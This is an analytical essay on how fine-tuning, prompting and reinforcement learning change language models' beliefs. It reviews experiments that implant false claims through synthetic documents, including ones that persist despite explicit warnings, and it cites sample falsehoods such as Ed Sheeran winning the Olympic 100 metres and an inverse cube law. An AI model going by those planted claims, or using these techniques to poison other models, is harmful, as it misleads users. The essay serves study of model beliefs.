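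Researchers trained one model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A second model judged whether the answers fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. Fine-tuning and instructions both made models use the false claims in such tasks, but direct editing mostly failed to.

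The methods differed more when the researchers challenged the claim. In one test, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Models that had the claim only in their instructions often dropped it, while fine-tuned models believed it only slightly less. In another test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns, and the fine-tuned models often argued back, citing details from the synthetic documents. Asking a different model, Qwen3-32B, to think longer before answering didn't remove implanted beliefs either.

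The warning is close to what an agent would need to correct its credence after training, but it doesn't provide a prior to return to or identify the false belief. A model that has only the warning and its present credences is like the agent whose records training has altered. Even if the model reasons well from what it has, it may keep the false belief.

The egregious claims were harder to implant. Models abandoned them more easily under criticism, and their internal activity differed between these claims and their genuine knowledge. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the mistakes in a text asserting that law, it correctly identified the law as false, so its credence in the law is hard to determine.

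From the trainers' point of view, this looks like fixed training, since they chose the belief in advance and would have produced the same documents whether or not it was true. From the model's point of view, it could still be learning. Someone who read thousands of textbooks and news reports that all agreed about the baking temperature of cakes would be reasonable to believe them, even if a forger had written every one. The egregious claims were harder to instill, which fits this reading, because a learner should need stronger evidence for a claim that conflicts with everything else it knows.

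A sensible reader would also notice that the documents had a common origin. If each of 40,000 documents multiplied the odds on a claim by 1.0001, together they would multiply the odds by about 55, raising a credence of 0.3 to 0.96. That would be right if the documents came from independent witnesses, but not if one person had forged them all. In Slocum and colleagues' comparison, diverse documents produced beliefs that carried over to new tasks better than those produced by paraphrases of a single text. This suggests that variety matters as well as repetition, though it doesn't show that the model treats variety as evidence of independence.

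### Text that warns against itself

Training a model on text that should not persuade anyone can help separate learning from the mere setting of credences. *Negation Neglect* reports fine-tuning Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on documents that describe a false event, with repeated warnings that it never happened. In one set, the singer Ed Sheeran wins the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. After fine-tuning, the model answered a wide range of questions as if he had won. Across several invented claims, the average belief rate rose from 2.5 percent to 88.6 percent.

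The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the claim as true, so it isn't exactly a credence. A rate of 88.6 percent could come from a model that is nearly certain of the claim in most contexts and disbelieves it in the rest. But the rate shouldn't have increased, however it is interpreted, because a document that repeatedly denies a claim is hardly a reason to start believing it.

According to *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news report on the work, the effect persisted when the documents were presented as fiction or as coming from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. Specific corrections reduced it more, and the average belief rate fell to 39.9 percent when the documents added that the sprinter Noah Lyles had actually won. Penman (*Epistemic Goggles*, 2026) likewise finds that models fine-tuned on documents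 labelled as fictional still believe the documents' core claims. Instead of adding more labels to the text, Penman proposes a separate trained module that edits the training updates.

The corrections make a difference, so this isn't purely fixed training. But even the corrected documents leave the model far more inclined to believe the claim than it was at first. Slanted training similarly leaves the agent in the running example with a credence of 0.4 after a bad report that supports only 0.1.

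In *Negation Neglect*, the models recognize the claims as false when they get the fine-tuning documents in a prompt, so they can understand the warnings. This supports the view that fine-tuning, at least on this kind of text, isn't rational from the model's own point of view, because it changes the weights in a way that the model's reading of the documents would not justify.

The source of a claim may sometimes affect what a model learns from training. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models trained on contradictory text adopt the more frequent claim, or the one whose source looks more trustworthy. Commenters in a LessWrong discussion of *Negation Neglect* also wondered whether the effect will last. One took it as evidence that synthetic documents work for surprising reasons and may become less reliable. Another suggested that models see so much true text labelled "fake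 news" during their original training that they learn to discount such labels. If so, ignoring the label may have been reasonable in that training, but it fails on documents whose labels are accurate.

### What happens to the other beliefs

If training directly changes only a model's credence in one claim, Jeffrey's rule determines how its other credences should change. A small experiment on Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters used probes to test whether their credences change this way. Training on synthetic documents implanted several claims, one of which was a set of wrong instructions for baking cakes, such as using frozen butter. The table gives the probe's average readings before and after training.

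| Statements | 3 billion, before | After | 8 billion, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The implanted claim | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Statements it makes more likely | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Negations of those statements | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

In the smaller model, credence in the related statements rose with credence in the implanted claim, roughly as it should. In the larger model it hardly changed, although credence in the implanted claim rose by 0.38. Either training also changed the larger model's view of how the claim bears on the other statements, or it implanted the claim without connecting it to anything. With a different false claim, that the results of arithmetic depend on location, the larger model's credence in the related statements did rise.

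Credences in a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Before training, the averages in the last two rows add up to 0.88 for the smaller model and 0.87 for the larger. After training, they add up to 1.09 and 0.80. The probe's output therefore needs some correction before it can be read as a credence.

More strangely, readings near 0 or 1 moved more than those in the middle. Related statements that the models had thought very unlikely rose the most, and negations that they had thought very likely fell the most. Conditionalization usually moves extreme credences less. Evidence that raises a credence of 0.3 to 0.9 would raise one of 0.001 only to about 0.02, and would not change a credence of exactly 0.

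Some of the movement may come from the measurement. If a probe becomes noisier after training, very high readings will tend to fall and very low ones to rise. Unrelated statements showed no such pattern, which suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation. But the gap between readings for plainly true and plainly false statements also narrowed. In the larger model, it fell from 0.88 to an average of about 0.73. Training on mathematical reasoning narrowed it almost as much, to 0.75, so a change of subject matter may explain part of the narrowing that appears to come from training on false facts.

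These results also seem to conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, whose models resisted the most implausible claims. But the two experiments used models of very different sizes, and one relied on probes while the other relied mostly on the models' answers. A probe's reading can move far from 0 without the model coming to act on the claim.

Hofweber and colleagues describe related work by Hase and others, who controlled for the quality of the original training text by training a model from scratch on partly artificial text with a known degree of inconsistency. The model's probabilities tracked that inconsistency fairly well, but existing methods of changing its beliefs afterwards fell far short of what an ideal Bayesian would do.

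### Evidence in the prompt

Reading a report in a conversation changes a model's answers without changing its weights, so it is a separate process from training. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues asked models for their prior odds, likelihood ratios and posterior odds in separate conversations, and checked whether the posterior odds fitted the other two. Among models from five families that had been through only the first stage of training, the larger and more capable ones fitted Bayes's theorem better. The score used to measure fit is a kind of correlation, so a model that always moved only half as far as it should could still score high.

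*AGM-Bench* reports less encouraging results from logic puzzles that test belief revision without numerical credences. All seven models usually accepted the new information and stayed consistent. But they often gave up beliefs that the new information didn't affect, and after several revisions they kept some beliefs they should have withdrawn. Models trained to reason, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster over a series of revisions. Those two models date from early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

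Beliefs from a prompt are also easier to dislodge. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model to believe whatever facts appeared in a tagged part of its prompt, using a few hundred documents per fact. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the model dropped the beliefs when someone challenged them over several turns. Beliefs implanted in the weights by 10,000 documents held up better.

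Together with *Negation Neglect*, this shows that models respond more sensibly to text in a prompt than to text they are trained on, but are easily talked out of the beliefs they form from a prompt. Their lasting beliefs come from training, which can instill a belief despite a plain warning in the text.

### Measuring the averaging condition

None of these experiments directly tests whether a model's present credences fit those it expects to have later. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) provides a general way to test this. It defines a model as coherent when its predictions meet the averaging condition.

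To check the condition, researchers have the model generate data from its own predictions, update it on those data, and record the new prediction. They repeat this many times, starting from the original model each time. If the condition holds, the new predictions should average out to the old one. The method needs no test data and no ideal Bayesian model for comparison.

A limited number of rounds will never average out exactly, so the researchers also need a statistical test, and they use a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and, before each round, bets that the next update will push the prediction in the same direction as earlier updates did on average. If the condition holds, these bets are at best fair, and the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore good evidence against the condition, and the researchers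 can stop as soon as it happens.

They also measure how serious a violation is with an *incoherence ratio*, the square of the average shift divided by the variance of the shifts. The ratio is zero for a model that satisfies the condition and infinite for one whose prediction moves by the same amount whatever the data. Under slanted training, the agent's credence goes up by 0.6 after a good report and by 0.1 after a bad one. The average shift is about 0.27, the variance is about 0.056, and the ratio is 1.28. More than half of the average squared shift is therefore predictable.

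For an agent that breaks the condition, Reason and colleagues work out the largest share of its wealth that a bookmaker can be certain of taking. Let D be the gap between its present prediction and the average of its expected later ones. For a single proposition, this is just the difference between the two credences. The largest guaranteed loss, as a share of wealth, is

D / (1 + D).

| Training | Gap D | Largest guaranteed loss | Incoherence ratio |
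|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed | 0.6 | 0.375 | Infinite |
| Slanted | About 0.27 | About 0.21 | 1.28 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fixed training shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the agent has $100. Today its credence that X is false is 0.7, so it will pay $43.75 for a ticket that pays $62.50 if X is false. Next week that credence will be 0.1, so it will sell an identical ticket for $6.25. The payouts on the two tickets cancel, so the agent is left with $62.50 whether or not X is false.

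The bookmaker can't use larger tickets because the agent must always have enough money to cover what it might owe on the contracts it has sold. Here the agent might owe $62.50, which is exactly what it has left. The matching ticket it holds doesn't count toward covering that amount. Reason and colleagues prove that no other set of bets does better, as long as every price is fair by the agent's credences at the time. If the training is slanted, the bookmaker needs an extra side bet, because the later price depends on the report.

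As with Huttegger's test, random training passes only because the table covers X alone. For X and the lottery's outcome together, the gap is about 0.27, so a bookmaker could take up to 21 percent of the agent's wealth, the same share as under slanted training. Reason and colleagues stress that being coherent about one target does not guarantee being coherent about another.

Their experiments used standard statistical models, decision-tree methods such as CatBoost, several kinds of neural network, and TabPFN, a model that predicts entries in data tables. They did not test language models. Exact Bayesian methods passed, as expected. CatBoost had a median ratio of 0.90 on the regression datasets, while simple logistic regression was below 0.01. A version of TabPFN was the most accurate model on seven of eight datasets, but on every classification dataset TabPFN was at least about ten times as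 incoherent as a less accurate approximation to Bayesian updating.

A model can predict well even when its current predictions differ from the expected value of its later ones. In one comparison, two methods started from identical predictions and updated differently, and the less coherent method was no less accurate afterwards. Incoherence shows that the earlier and later predictions are inconsistent, but not which are wrong. It did affect decisions about which data to collect next. Two formulas that are equivalent for any coherent model led to different choices between 26 and 80 percent of the time. But how much harm a wrong choice did depended on the model's accuracy, not on how incoherent it was.

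Applying the method to fine-tuning would take care, since the rounds use data that the model expects. Presumably no model expects documents about Ed Sheeran's gold medal, and a large change of credence after a real surprise needn't violate the averaging condition. Researchers would have to ask the model before training which documents it thinks its trainers will use, train copies of it on samples of those documents, and compare the copies' average credence with the original model's. A model that knew its trainers would succeed in implanting a particular belief would fail this test, just as an agent facing fixed training does.

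### Reinforcement learning and Bayes's theorem

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which they reward some outputs more than others. There is a sense in which this is Bayesian updating, and it is easy to misunderstand. Trainers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. Training then aims to maximize

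average reward − β × divergence from the original model.

The best possible model under this rule satisfies

new probability of an output = original probability × e^(reward/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, one can rewrite the quantity to be maximized as β log Z minus β times the divergence between the new model and this solution. Z doesn't depend on the new model, and a divergence is never negative, so the best choice is to make it zero.

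In 2022, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues pointed out that this has the form of Bayes's theorem, with the original model as the prior, e^(reward/β) as the likelihood, and the trained model as the posterior. Without the penalty, the best model would produce only the outputs with the highest reward, and everything else the original model had learned about which outputs are likely would be lost.

Suppose that, when asked whether X is true, the model says "yes" with probability 0.3 and "no" with probability 0.7. Its trainers give a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If β is about 0.33, then e^(1/β) is about 21, and the trained model says "yes" with probability 0.9. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 21 would produce the same shift.

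The evidence in question is that an answer passed the grader, which isn't evidence about X. Suppose the original model says "yes" to X 30% of the time, and the grader passes every "yes" but only one "no" in 21. Nine in ten of the answers that pass are then "yes", and the trained model reproduces that proportion. Its "posterior" of 0.9 is the probability that the original model said "yes", given that its answer passed. The arithmetic is the same as for the message that could have taken a conditionalizer from 0.3 to 0.9, but that message depended on whether X was true, whereas the grader would pass the same answers if X were false.

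The result is better if the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. Suppose the grader passes every correct answer and one wrong answer in 21. The model will then say "yes" with probability 0.9 if X is true and 0.02 if it is false. As credences, these probabilities track the truth, but they still aren't what conditionalization requires. An agent that knew the set-up would see that it could end at 0.9 only if X were true, so its credence in X given that it ends there should be 1. The credences it foresees also average 0.284, slightly below its prior of 0.3. The penalty has kept them too close to the prior.

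Treating output probabilities as credences is a further mistake when the model can't know the answer. Suppose the available evidence on each of a large set of questions supports "yes" with probability 0.7, as a good report does for X, and the original model says "yes" 70 percent of the time. If its trainers reward correct answers and keep β at 0.33, the best model will say "yes" about 89 percent of the time. As they lower β, this figure approaches 100 percent, because always giving the more likely answer earns the most reward.

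Hofweber and colleagues' ratio would then indicate a credence close to 1. But the model may still represent the evidence as before, and it might turn down a bet on X at $0.80. The training has taught it which answer to give, which is different from making it certain. Trainers who want a model's answers to express its credences could ask it for a number and base the reward on the Brier score, because the best number to give on these questions is then 0.7.
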